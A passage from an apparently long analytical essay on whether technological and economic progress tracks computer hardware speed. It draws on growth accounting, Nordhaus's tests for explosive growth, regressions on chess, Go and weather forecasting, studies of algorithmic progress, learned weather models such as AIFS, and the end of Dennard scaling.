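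Trammell describes three possibilities for when computers do all the research. If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input grows, the ceiling doesn't matter and the usual condition for acceleration applies. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate indefinitely. For chips, with a λ of 1 and a β of 0.2, the ceiling would have to rise by more than 15 percent with each doubling of performance for progress to keep accelerating.

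Nobody knows how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past. If so, we can't locate the ceiling from Bloom's data, because research on chips grew by only about 7 percent a year and probably never reached it. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time and checking at what size extra agents stop helping.

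AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since they can start with identical knowledge and share their results without years of training. Trammell expects this easier coordination to raise the ceiling a lot, but perhaps only once. AI researchers could also speed up research in ways that don't depend on their number, for example by getting better at choosing experiments.

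Coordination doesn't help when an experiment can't begin until another has finished. A project of fifty experiments, each of which takes a week to compute and depends on the result of the previous one, takes about a year. A laboratory with a hundred times the throughput can try a hundred variations at each step, and by choosing the best it may need fewer steps. But each step still takes a week unless the laboratory can split up the computation within an experiment or run it on hardware with higher serial speed.

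At recent growth rates, serial speed doubles in about seven years, while the throughput of the largest supercomputers doubles in about eighteen months. If long chains of experiments set the pace of research, a forecast based on throughput would predict in eighteen months the same gain in research speed that would actually take about seven years.

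## What national productivity statistics show

If bottlenecks hold research back, computers could improve enormously while the rest of technology advances at its usual pace. National productivity statistics offer the broadest evidence on this because they cover nearly every industry. For decades, economists have used a method called growth accounting to estimate how much of the growth in these figures came from computers.

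### How growth accounting divides the credit

The method starts with labour productivity, which is output per hour of work. It can rise because workers have more equipment or more skills, or because firms get more out of the equipment and skills they already have:

growth of output per hour = Σ *s*ⱼ × (growth of capital *j* per hour) + *s*_L × (growth of skills) + growth of total factor productivity

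Here *s*ⱼ is the share of income earned by capital of type *j*, and *s*_L is the share earned by workers. The formula uses income shares because an input in a competitive market earns roughly what it adds to output. If computers earn 4 percent of income and computer capital per hour grows by 10 percent a year, they add 0.4 percentage points to growth. Statisticians try to adjust for quality, so a machine twice as powerful counts as roughly two machines.

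The next step is to divide total factor productivity growth among industries, weighting each industry's growth by its sales relative to the economy's output. If chip makers' sales equal 1 percent of output and their productivity rises 30 percent in a year, they contribute 0.3 percentage points to the economy's productivity growth.

Computers can raise growth through greater use of computer capital, productivity gains in making computers, or productivity gains in other industries. Only gains in other industries would be evidence that hardware drives technology in general. An insurer that buys cheaper computers may handle more claims per clerk without having found a better way to do anything else, and in the statistics this gain counts as a contribution from computer capital. Productivity gains in making computers are the hardware progress that the argument starts from. Even gains in other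 industries would be weak evidence, because they are measured as a remainder that also includes better management and errors in the data.

### The boom of 1995–2004

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer revolution was visible everywhere except in the productivity data. One reason was that computers were still too small a share of the capital stock to contribute much. Then American productivity growth roughly doubled in the mid-1990s. *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival* describes an emerging consensus, based on work by Dale Jorgenson and others, that both making and using information technology had contributed substantially to the acceleration. Early studies of the late 1990s attributed about two thirds of it to information technology.

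*Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) applies the same accounting to a longer period. It counts software and communications equipment, as well as computers, as information technology. The table gives contributions to US productivity growth outside farming and government, in percentage points a year.

| Source of growth | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
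|---|---|---|---|
| More information technology per hour worked | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Productivity in making information technology | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Productivity in other industries | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| Other capital, skills and adjustments | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| **Growth of output per hour** | **1.56** | **3.06** | **1.56** |

Making and using information technology accounts for about half of the acceleration after 1995. Nearly all of the rest came from productivity in other industries, which had barely grown for two decades and then grew by almost 1 percent a year.

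The boom that ended in 2004 is the best evidence in the national statistics that computers raised productivity generally, but it lasted only about nine years. Under proportional tracking, the gains should have kept growing after 2004, because computers were faster than ever. Logarithmic tracking doesn't fit the timing well either. In Nordhaus's series, computing per dollar improved fastest between 1985 and 1995, so the boom should have come a decade earlier unless firms took that long to respond.

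Some of the decline in the contribution from making computers came from manufacturers moving production abroad, rather than from any change in technology. The share of US output that came from computer hardware, communications equipment and chips fell by more than 70 percent from its peak in 2000. A given improvement in chips therefore added less to American growth, even if it was just as useful to buyers.

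### Computing costs after 2004

In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) matched the prices of processors to their scores on the SPEC benchmarks. They conclude that the cost of computing kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s. Productivity growth had slowed in many countries about a decade earlier, so a slower fall in computing costs does not seem to explain the slowdown. They think growth was limited by organisation and the need for related inventions, since computing power was plentiful.

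Their regressions support a weaker version of this claim. They report the falls in base-10 logarithms, which look much smaller than the equivalent percentages, so the table gives them as percentages.

| Fall in the cost of computing, percent a year | 2000–2005 | 2005–2015 | 2015–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processors, average of four benchmarks | 36 | 19 | 3 |
| Ordinary processors, throughput on integer tasks | 44 | 22 | 11 |
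| Ordinary processors, speed on a single integer task | 22 | 13 | 5 |
| Graphics processors | – | 28 | 17 |

Computing costs kept falling fast after 2005, but those of ordinary processors fell only about half as fast as before. The throughput of these processors kept rising at nearly its old rate until the mid-2010s, so the claim that nothing slowed until then fits their throughput better than their cost. Measured by cost, hardware improvement slowed at about the same time as productivity growth, as logarithmic tracking predicts.

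But the decline in hardware costs slowed again after 2015, and this time productivity growth did not slow with it. US labour productivity grew by 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019 and has grown by 2.2 percent a year since, even though ordinary processors were hardly getting cheaper. Graphics processors were still improving quickly, but few firms outside computing relied on them before the 2020s.

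### Explanations for the missing gains

Some economists think the gains are real but missing from the statistics. Byrne and colleagues found good evidence of this for chips. The official price index for microprocessors hardly fell in 2012, while a Federal Reserve index based on the prices and performance of newly introduced chips fell 36 percent a year between 2006 and 2011. Coyle and Hampton cite another index, based on transistor counts, in which both the boom of the 1990s and the later slowdown are milder than in official figures.

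Measurement errors would have to be very large to explain the whole slowdown. If productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate, output per hour in 2012 would have been about 13 percent higher than it was. The industries that make information technology have never accounted for as much as 7 percent of output, so the missing output would be nearly twice what they all produce. The errors would also have to have grown after 2004, since a constant error would lower measured growth equally in both periods and could not explain the slowdown.

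Another explanation is that the gains are delayed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that a general-purpose technology raises productivity only after firms have reorganised around it. A factory that installs flexible machinery also has to reassign jobs and renegotiate with suppliers. This work has lasting value, but accountants mostly treat it as a cost, so measured productivity can fall before it rises. According to *Will history repeat itself?*, productivity growth also slowed during electrification, at about the same stage as it did after 2004, then accelerated.

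The delay argument is plausible, but one precedent is weak evidence, and supporters can use the argument to explain away almost any disappointing result unless they say how long the delay should be. It also implies that hardware doesn't determine the pace of progress. If firms need ten years to reorganise, faster computers in the meantime won't help much.

Robert Gordon's explanation is that computing matters less than earlier inventions did. Electricity, engines and running water changed most of daily life, whereas computers mainly changed how people handle information and entertain themselves. He thinks the resulting boost to productivity largely ended after about a decade. The longer record supports his view. Estimates compiled by Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, show US total factor productivity growth rising from the late nineteenth century, peaking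 in the 1950s and slowing sharply after 1970. Between 2000 and 2014 it averaged 1.0 percent a year.

Byrne and colleagues argued that the information technology revolution was not over, because chips were still improving quickly. They projected labour productivity growth of about 1.8 percent a year, or 2.5 percent if faster progress in information technology spread to other industries. But the higher projection depends on these gains spreading, which is disputed.

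### A rough limit on the effect of faster hardware

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how strongly progress depends on hardware. Suppose the rate of progress is proportional to *S*^ε, where *S* is hardware speed and ε is the elasticity. If hardware improves a millionfold while productivity growth at most doubles, then

ε ≤ ln 2 / ln 1,000,000 = 0.693 / 13.8 ≈ 0.05

Proportional tracking requires an elasticity of 1.

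A millionfold improvement is realistic, since by Nordhaus's decade rates computing per dollar rose between three and four million times from 1975 to 2004. Comparing the average for 1974–1995 with that for 1995–2004 gives a slightly higher estimate of hardware's effect, because only about fifteen years separate the midpoints of the two periods. Computing per dollar rose roughly 30,000-fold over that interval, which gives an elasticity of 0.07. Total factor productivity growth nearly tripled between the same periods, which gives 0.10. But this comparison uses the best nine years on record. Comparing 1974–1995 with 2004–2012 instead gives an estimate of zero, because productivity growth didn't rise at all.

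All of these estimates assume that nothing else was slowing progress down. If ideas were getting harder to find over the same years, as Bloom and colleagues concluded, faster computers might have been helping a great deal just to keep progress steady. Let *D* be the factor by which progress became harder to achieve, after subtracting the help from having more researchers. The limit becomes

ε ≤ ln(2*D*) / ln 1,000,000

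| Rise in difficulty not offset by more researchers | Highest possible elasticity |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| 10-fold | 0.22 |
| 100-fold | 0.38 |
| 500,000-fold | 1 |

The bound is therefore much less firm than it first appears. We also can't take *D* directly from measurements of research productivity, because the researchers being measured already had better computers to help them. The more the computers helped, the faster the underlying difficulty must have risen to produce the same measurements, and we can't separate the two effects using national data.

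Technological progress still looks very unlikely to track hardware speed proportionally. US total factor productivity rose by only about 30 percent between 1975 and 2004, according to Byrne and colleagues' figures. For research to have become 500,000 times harder over that period, each 1 percent improvement would have had to take about 66 percent more research than the last. Bloom and colleagues' estimate of β for the US economy implies an increase of only a little over 3 percent each time. An elasticity of 0.2 is much easier to reconcile with the data.

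### Nordhaus's tests for explosive growth

The elasticity describes the past, but growth could still accelerate sharply if computers become able to replace most other inputs. Nordhaus designed tests to see whether this had begun.

His model is simpler than the research equations discussed earlier because computers don't speed up invention in it. Labour and *information capital* (computers, software and similar equipment) produce everything, and information capital improves at a constant rate. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is below 1, labour becomes the bottleneck, as in the research models. If it is above 1, information capital does a growing share of the work, including producing more information capital, and growth accelerates without limit.

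In one simulation, Nordhaus holds the number of workers constant, makes capital improve by 10 percent a year and sets the elasticity at 1.25. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then accelerates sharply after about seventy years. Capital ends up with nearly all the income, but total output grows so fast that wages are also rising 200 percent a year by year 80.

He first looked at whether consumers had moved their spending towards products that were rapidly getting cheaper, which would increase the fastest-improving industries' share of the economy and raise its average growth. Data on 89 categories of US consumption since 1929 show a slight shift away from such products, which has reduced annual growth by perhaps 0.1 percentage points.

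He then ran six tests on production.

| What the model predicts | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is above 1 | Close to 1, and too uncertain to tell | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth accelerates | It has slowed since 1970 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up by nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
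| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell slowly after 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Rising, led by intellectual property such as software | Positive |
| Productivity accelerates in industries outside information technology | No broad acceleration | Negative |

The last test addresses the claim that statistics miss progress in computing. If the statistics understate the quality of a carmaker's computers, they also understate its inputs, which makes the carmaker look unusually productive. Unmeasured improvements in computers should therefore show up as productivity growth in the industries that use them, but Nordhaus found no such pattern. The test can't detect unmeasured improvements in products that consumers use directly, such as phones.

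Nordhaus defined the start of a singularity as economic growth of 20 percent a year. In his simulation, growth reaches that rate when capital receives about 80 percent of income. If the trend in capital's share continues, this would happen around 2100, give or take twenty years. On the trend in information capital, reaching the same level would take more than a century. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

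The tests are good evidence that no explosion was under way by 2014, but the projected dates are less convincing. They come from extending past trends, and growth in the study's own simulation stays unremarkable until shortly before it takes off. The model also leaves out the possibility that research speeds up, so the results are of little use in predicting the effects of machines that improve their own designs.

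### American productivity in 2025 and 2026

US productivity growth has picked up since Nordhaus wrote. Output per hour outside farming was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports an annualized increase of 3.6 percent over the previous quarter. Since late 2019, growth has averaged 2.2 percent a year, well above the rate in the previous business cycle but about the same as the average since 1889, which Byrne and colleagues put at 2¼ percent.

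Quarterly productivity growth is too noisy to reveal much about AI. The Productivity Institute reported growth of 4.9 percent at an annual rate for the third quarter of 2025, but only 1.9 percent over the full year to that quarter. Revisions also change the figures. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its average growth rate for the current business cycle from 2.0 to 2.2 percent, mostly because it had revised down the number of hours worked in 2024 and 2025. The latest figure may change too, because the government has since raised its estimate of third-quarter economic growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent, according to RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026).

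The improvement may have causes other than AI. Hiring Lab interprets the 2.9 percent growth in the year to early 2026 partly as a recovery from the slump that followed a hiring surge in 2022.

Nordhaus's test of capital's share looks more positive than before. Workers received 53.0 percent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947. At the rate of increase Nordhaus used, capital's share would rise from the remaining 47 percent to the test's threshold of 80 percent in about seventy years, so his projected date of around 2100 has hardly changed.

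Software seems to have been important in the recent acceleration. In *Is Software Eating the World?*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) cite their own forthcoming estimate that making and using software accounted for about half of US labour productivity growth, and for about half of its acceleration since 2017. Industries that produce software are only about 6 percent of the economy outside farming, but they contributed more than 40 percent of the acceleration in total factor productivity. Similarly, much of the improvement in the 1990s came from making computers and chips. Generative AI can't have started the recent acceleration, because it began in 2017.

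National accounts can't yet separate AI's contribution from that of other software, because AI has no category of its own and its costs are spread across software, computing equipment and data. If a bank buys a server, statisticians count it as an investment, but they may count a monthly fee for an AI model on someone else's servers as an everyday expense. The model then appears as part of the software industry's output rather than as capital that the bank uses. Existing price indexes also miss much of the improvement in AI services. Because a few companies do most of the investing, national averages may mainly reflect those companies.

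Bontadini and colleagues propose a new price index that tracks the cost of what an AI model can do, whichever part of the system made it cheaper. This would help measure how quickly AI is spreading. But the index combines the effects of faster chips and better algorithms, so a fall in it wouldn't show how much of the progress came from hardware.

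## How much of the progress in chess, weather forecasting and other fields came from hardware

National statistics combine industries that use a lot of computing with industries that use hardly any, so they dilute any effect of faster computers. The effect is easier to measure within a single field, if there are records of both performance and computing use. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected such records for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They conclude that computing power explains between 49 and 94 percent of the improvement, depending on the field.

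### Five fields that run on computation

For chess, Thompson and colleagues compared the Elo ratings of programs from 1957 to 2019 with the number of positions they could examine per second. (A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent wins about 65 percent of the time.) For Go, they compared ratings with operations per second, starting in 1990 because little information survives about the computers that ran earlier programs. For weather, they compared the errors in temperature forecasts by NOAA, the US forecasting agency, with the capacity of its computers.

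The other two data sets are much smaller. Proteins are chains of molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and researchers compete to predict these shapes in a contest called CASP, which scores each prediction from 0 to 100. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers from the contest and could work out the computing power used for only five entries. For oil, they wanted to study four companies but ended up using only BP's exploratory offshore wells. ExxonMobil and Total had too few data points, and Chevron's success rate jumped implausibly between 0 and 100 percent.

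In each field they fitted the line

*Y* = *a* + *b* log₁₀*C*

where *Y* is performance, *C* is computing power, and *b* is the gain from ten times as much computing.

| Field and measure | Observations | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation explained by computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Elo rating | 31 | 242 points | 88% |
| Go, Elo rating | 104 | 246 points | 49% |
| Temperature three days ahead, average error | 22 | 0.33°F less | 94% |
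| Temperature seven days ahead, average error | 18 | 0.30°F less | 73% |
| Protein folding, score out of 100 | 5 | 6.7 points | 87% |
| BP wells, success rate after removing the time trend | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% |

The weather result shows how the relationship works. For forecasts three days ahead, the fitted line is

error = 5.00 − 0.33 log₁₀*C*

with the error in degrees Fahrenheit and *C* in billions of operations per second. A machine that performs a billion operations per second gives an error of 5 degrees, ten billion gives 4.67 and a hundred billion gives 4.34. The first third of a degree costs an extra nine billion operations per second, and the next costs an extra ninety billion.

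NOAA's forecasts kept improving because its computing power grew by about 51 percent a year, or tenfold every five and a half years. Between 1972 and 2017 it had about eight tenfold increases. At a third of a degree for each one, errors should have fallen by 2.7 degrees. They fell by 2.8 degrees, from 5.8 to 3.0.

Weather forecasts have tracked computing speed logarithmically. They improved by about 0.06 degrees a year when NOAA's computers performed a few million operations per second, and by about the same amount when the computers were a hundred million times as fast. If accuracy had risen in proportion to speed, the yearly improvement would have grown a hundred-millionfold too.

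The computation a chess program needs grows rapidly as it looks further ahead, because the number of possible continuations multiplies with every move. If each player has ten options, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining a million. In weather forecasting, computers divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the width of the boxes takes about eight times as much computation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) narrowed its boxes from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016, which by this rule took about 13,000 times as much computation.

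The rule for boxes is a power law, not a logarithm, and Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws to their data. In their power-law fit, ten times the computing cuts the three-day error by about 8 percent. This fit explains 92 percent of the variation, compared with 94 percent for the logarithmic one, so the data can't really establish that exponential growth in computing produces linear gains. This hardly affects the choice between proportional and logarithmic tracking, because with either curve steady improvement requires computing power to keep multiplying, and a computer that stays at the same speed produces no further gains.

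### What the correlation leaves open

The range of 49 to 94 percent measures how closely performance follows computing power across the data points, not how much of the improvement computing caused. The calendar year alone accounts for 98 percent of the variation in the logarithm of NOAA's computing power, so Thompson and colleagues could have replaced computing power with the date and explained the weather forecasting data about as well.

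Over the same years, forecasters also got more satellites and a better understanding of the atmosphere, and programmers found better ways to solve the equations. Hiring probably doesn't explain the better forecasts, since NOAA went from nearly 13,000 employees in 1997 to 11,000 in 2015. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate for computing power implicitly includes the new algorithms that people needed to use it.

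A stricter test in the same paper compares changes from one observation to the next, which removes the shared upward trend. The share of variation that computing explains falls from 88 to 3 percent in chess, from 49 to 24 percent in Go, and from 85 to 18 percent in oil. In weather it falls from 94 to 37 percent for forecasts three days ahead, and for four to seven days ahead the effect is too small to distinguish from chance. Only protein folding still shows a close fit, based on four data points. The test can understate the effect of hardware, because programmers may need years to take advantage of a new machine. But it shows that much of the original result came from the shared trend.

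The oil estimate illustrates the problem. BP's computing power rose about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020, which at 43 percentage points per tenfold increase should have raised its success rate by 228 points. In the same regression, the growing difficulty of drilling is estimated to lower the rate by 14 points a year, or 294 points over the period. I would expect very large, mostly offsetting effects from a regression used to separate two things that rose together, so I wouldn't put much weight on either number.

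To show that computing caused the gains, Thompson and colleagues point to tests that practitioners run themselves rather than to statistics. NOAA can take a calculation that has to finish within an hour, let it run for two, and check whether the forecast improves. They add that organisations have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these computers, which they would hardly have done if cheaper ones worked as well. I find this convincing as evidence that more computing helps, but it doesn't show how much worse forecasts would be today if hardware had improved more slowly, because forecasters with slower machines would have had more reason to look for better methods.

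Computing power can also grow because people spend more on it, even if hardware doesn't improve. In 2008 the creators of the Go program MoGo ran it on supercomputers, and spending on computing for Go peaked again in 2016 with AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol. Some of the progress in Go that the regression attributes to computing is therefore due to larger budgets.

Finally, Thompson and colleagues chose fields in which computing obviously matters. They suggest that their findings apply widely in science and engineering because many fields use similar techniques. The findings may hold for other kinds of simulation and search, but we can't draw conclusions about technology in general from a sample that leaves out fields that use little computing.

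### Changing only the machine or only the program

A better way to separate hardware from software is to keep one fixed. Chess is ideal for this because old programs still run on new computers. Grace (2013) collected several such comparisons in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for MIRI. In 2008 the Swedish rating list moved to computers with twice the processor speed, four times as many processor cores and a newer type of operating system, and the average program gained 120 points. Grace subtracted the usual effects of the extra cores and the operating system, which left 0 to 30 points for the doubled speed. Chess programmers' rule of thumb was that doubling the speed added 60 points and doubling the number of processors added 40, which implies that serial speed helped more than the same increase in throughput from extra processors.

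The number of positions that chess programs examined per second doubled about every two years, and their ratings rose by 38 points a year. If each doubling adds 60 points, faster search accounts for 28 of those 38 points, or about three quarters. If each doubling adds 30, it accounts for just over a third. Both estimates overstate the role of hardware, because programmers also raise the number of positions per second when they find quicker ways to evaluate a position.

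Thompson and colleagues cite a test that kept the machine fixed instead. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue needed 480 specialised processors to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A modern program would have played at Kasparov's level on a single desktop computer from 1994. Better software could therefore have replaced a supercomputer, although programmers developed that software on modern computers.

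In Go, tests with fixed programs suggest a large role for hardware. Grace reports that doubling the computation added roughly 100 points in the middle of the range, or about 330 points for a tenfold increase, more than the 246 estimated by the regression. The gains shrank as the programs got stronger, and chess showed the same pattern, so even the logarithmic rule may overstate the gains from hardware at high levels of play.

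### Better methods in six fields

Grace studied how quickly algorithms improve because this might indicate how quickly an AI could improve itself. In the six areas she examined, gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware, which would mean that hardware accounted for between half and two thirds of the combined progress.

| Field | Progress | Role of hardware |
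|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year | About half, but the estimates are noisy |
| Go | About one handicap stone a year | About half |
| Physics simulations | Varies | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | Record grew by 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |
| Mixed integer programming (a kind of optimisation) | Speed roughly doubled each year | None, as these gains come from software alone |
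| Boolean satisfiability (a kind of logic puzzle) | 5–15 percent a year | None, as contests used fixed hardware |
| Machine learning | Ever smaller gains in accuracy | Not separated |

The even split between hardware and software relies mostly on two areas, games (chess and Go) and physics simulations, and Grace warns that people picked the simulations after the fact to show gains from software. Results on logic puzzles show how much this kind of selection matters. In contests, where most problems were chosen in advance, programs improved by 5 to 15 percent a year. But in a set of examples that a researcher selected to illustrate fast progress, the time to solve one puzzle fell from half an hour in 1994 to a hundredth of a second in 2001.

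The figures are also old. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that they include nothing after 2013 and that machine learning has sped up since. The rough match between the rates of progress in algorithms and hardware is still striking, and Hanson suggests it occurs because better hardware makes better algorithms possible.

A much broader survey found no typical ratio. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) identified 113 families of algorithms from 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers. Each family gives exact solutions to one problem. They counted an improvement when a new algorithm needed fewer steps in the worst case as the problem grows. For hardware, they used the SPEC integer benchmark, which mainly reflects serial speed.

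About half of the algorithm families barely improved, while 14 percent improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, usually because someone found a way to avoid checking every possible combination. How much the rest improved depends heavily on the size of the problem.

| Size of problem | Yearly improvement of the median family | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
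| One thousand items | 6% | 18% |
| One million items | 15% | 30% |
| One billion items | 28% | 43% |

The speedup from a better algorithm can grow with the size of the problem. To sort a list of *n* items, a simple method takes about *n*² steps and a good one takes about *n* log₂*n*. The good method is about 100 times as fast for a thousand items and about 50,000 times as fast for a million.

Any division of credit between hardware and algorithms is somewhat arbitrary because the two are complements. Faster machines let people attempt larger problems, and better algorithms are worth more on larger problems. If a laboratory buys a faster computer and moves from sorting a thousand items to sorting a million, the advantage of the good sorting method it already had grows from about 100-fold to about 50,000-fold. In this case, neither the computer nor the sorting method would have achieved much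 alone.

Sherry and Thompson also found that researchers improved 34 percent of the known families in the 1970s and a smaller share in later decades, when they had far better computers. This is some evidence against the idea that faster hardware speeds up the search for algorithms. But many of these problems had no room left for improvement. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that around half of the problems already have an algorithm that is essentially as good as possible.

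Li and colleagues studied how much more we can gain by accepting approximate answers. A famous example is the travelling salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest route through a list of stops. Finding the exact answer for one list of 85,900 stops took the equivalent of 136 years on one processor. An approximate method can find a route through up to 100,000 stops in minutes, and that route is at most one and a half times as long as the shortest one.

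Gains like that are rare. Most of the 118 problems in the survey gained nothing from approximation, and only about a fifth benefited significantly. But for a few, approximation produced a larger speedup than any hardware could. Splitting a problem among many processors rarely makes it more than a million times faster, even on a supercomputer.

These figures cover only methods with a proven limit on their error. Neural networks also give approximate answers, but usually without such a guarantee, and Li and colleagues suspect that this will make them less robust than the algorithms they replace. Neural networks have nevertheless done remarkably well in protein folding and weather forecasting.

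### AlphaFold and learned weather models

Two of the five data points for protein folding are AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, neural networks that Google DeepMind trained on proteins whose shapes were already known. The computing used by entries rose about 29,000-fold over the six years in the data. According to the regression, that increase should add 30 points to the score.

But more computing helped much less when researchers kept the same method. Thompson and colleagues report a test in which Rosetta@home, a project that runs on volunteers' computers, tried more candidate shapes for each protein. For the hardest proteins, ten times the computing improved the score by 3 percent according to their text, but by only 0.3 points out of 100 according to their table. Even if we take the larger figure as 3 full points, a 29,000-fold increase would add only 13 points. More than half of the 30 points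 would then have come from better methods. AlphaFold still needed a lot of computing for training, so it might not have worked on the hardware of twenty years earlier. The figure for AlphaFold 1's computing is a guess based on a similar program.

Learned weather models are a clearer test because agencies run them alongside the older physics-based models. A physics-based model calculates how air, heat and moisture will move, while a learned model predicts the weather using patterns from decades of past data. ECMWF put its learned model, AIFS, into regular service in February 2025 and reported that it used about a thousandth as much energy per forecast as the physics-based model (ECMWF, 2025). According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS's errors are 5 to 15 percent lower than those of the physics-based model for most variables, up to 15 days ahead.

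NOAA followed with an AI weather system in December 2025. Jacobs reports in *NOAA's new AI weather system promises faster forecasts with less computing power* that the system's main learned model produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3 percent of the computing that the physics-based model needs. NOAA says that the new model improves forecasts of large-scale weather and tropical storm paths. By Thompson's weather equation, a cut in computing that large should instead make three-day temperature forecasts about 0.8 degrees worse, which would undo roughly fourteen years of progress.

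The evidence on storms is especially good. *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season* (Jacobs, 2025) describes a preliminary comparison of forecasts for 13 Atlantic storms. Five days ahead, DeepMind's model missed a storm's position by 165 nautical miles on average, compared with 360 for NOAA's physics-based model. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a later paper in which DeepMind found that its three-day forecasts were as accurate as earlier two-day ones.

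Physics-based models still have advantages. ECMWF's has a resolution of 9 kilometres, compared with 31 for the learned model AIFS. AIFS also tends to underestimate how strong tropical storms will become. A 2026 paper described by Lee (2026), in *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*, found that ECMWF's physics-based model consistently beat three learned models at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. This is probably because the learned models' training data contain no examples that extreme. Combining the two approaches may work best. According to Unofficial Networks (2025), NOAA's hybrid set of forecasts consistently outperforms either kind alone.

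The low energy use of a learned model leaves out training, although training AIFS took surprisingly little. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025), in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, report that training took about three days, apparently on 64 graphics processors. The finished model makes a ten-day forecast in two and a half minutes on one such processor, so training used as much computing as about 110,000 forecasts. If a physics-based forecast takes a thousand times as much energy as a learned one, training used only as much energy as about 110 physics-based forecasts, or four weeks' worth at four a day.

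AIFS depends more on the computation that produced its training data. Historical measurements of temperature and wind don't cover every point of the atmosphere, so AIFS learned mainly from ERA5, a reconstruction that ECMWF made by running a physics-based model over the historical record. Its resolution is about 31 kilometres, according to *AIFS-SUBS* (2026). *HealDA* (2026) explains that, for each 12-hour period, the system searches for the starting conditions that best fit both the observations and its own previous forecast. AIFS learned from the years 1979 to 2022, which contain about 32,000 such periods. Daryl Kleist, a deputy director at NOAA's modelling centre, says that much of the skill of its learned models comes from training on such data.

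Learned models reuse the stored results of past computation, so accuracy no longer depends on how much computing goes into each new forecast. Their success therefore doesn't show that forecasting could have done without decades of supercomputing. Slower hardware after 1980 might have delayed these models by making the reconstruction coarser or later, even though they need little computing to run. Thompson's regression can't capture this reliance on past computation, because it compares each year's forecasts only with the computers NOAA had that year.

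The operational models also rely on physics every day, because each forecast starts from an estimate of the current weather that a physics-based system calculates. Researchers are now trying to replace that step too. HealDA, a neural network, produces such an estimate in under a second on one graphics processor, but it was trained on ERA5. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a system that predicts the weather directly from observations and began to run in real time in November 2026. If it becomes as accurate as the other models, forecasters will no longer need a supercomputer to estimate the current weather before each forecast.

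## What happened when processors stopped getting faster

In chess and weather forecasting, faster machines and better methods arrived together for decades, so regressions can't reliably separate their effects. The sudden break in hardware progress around 2004 offers a better test. If progress elsewhere depends on faster processors, it should have slowed after that, most of all where people relied on the kind of speed that had stopped improving.

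### Why clock speeds stopped rising

For decades, chip makers got extra speed almost for free whenever they shrank their transistors. Engineers call this *Dennard scaling*, after Robert Dennard of IBM. The heat from a transistor is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it must move for each volt), the square of its voltage, and the number of times it switches per second. Each new generation of transistors was about 30 percent shorter. Capacitance and voltage fell by 30 percent and the switching rate rose by 40 percent, so the heat from each transistor changed by a factor of

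0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4 ≈ 0.5

The same area held twice as many transistors, and each gave off half the heat, so the chip ran 40 percent faster without getting hotter.

But voltage could not keep falling, because at very low voltages transistors don't switch off completely and current leaks through them. With a constant voltage, the heat from each transistor changes by a factor of 0.7 (capacitance) × 1.4 (clock rate), or about 1, so doubling the number of transistors doubles the total heat. Even if the clock rate stays the same, doubling the number of transistors raises the total heat by 40 percent.

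In *Measuring Moore's Law*, the economist Flamm (2021) dates the end of rising clock rates to 2003 or 2004, when chips became too hot for cheap cooling systems. Intel's Pentium 4 reached its clock rate limit in 2004. The Core 2 Duo, which replaced it in 2006, had a much lower clock rate, but it did more work in each clock cycle and had two cores. Adding cores eventually produces too much heat as well, and researchers projected that by 2018 a chip might have to keep up to half its cores switched off.

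Flamm measured how quickly Intel's desktop processors improved on the SPEC benchmarks. Running one program at a time mainly tests serial speed, while running several copies at once tests throughput.

| Period | One program, integer tasks | One program, mathematical tasks | Several copies, integer tasks | Several copies, mathematical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2000 | 58% a year | 64% | 62% | 72% |
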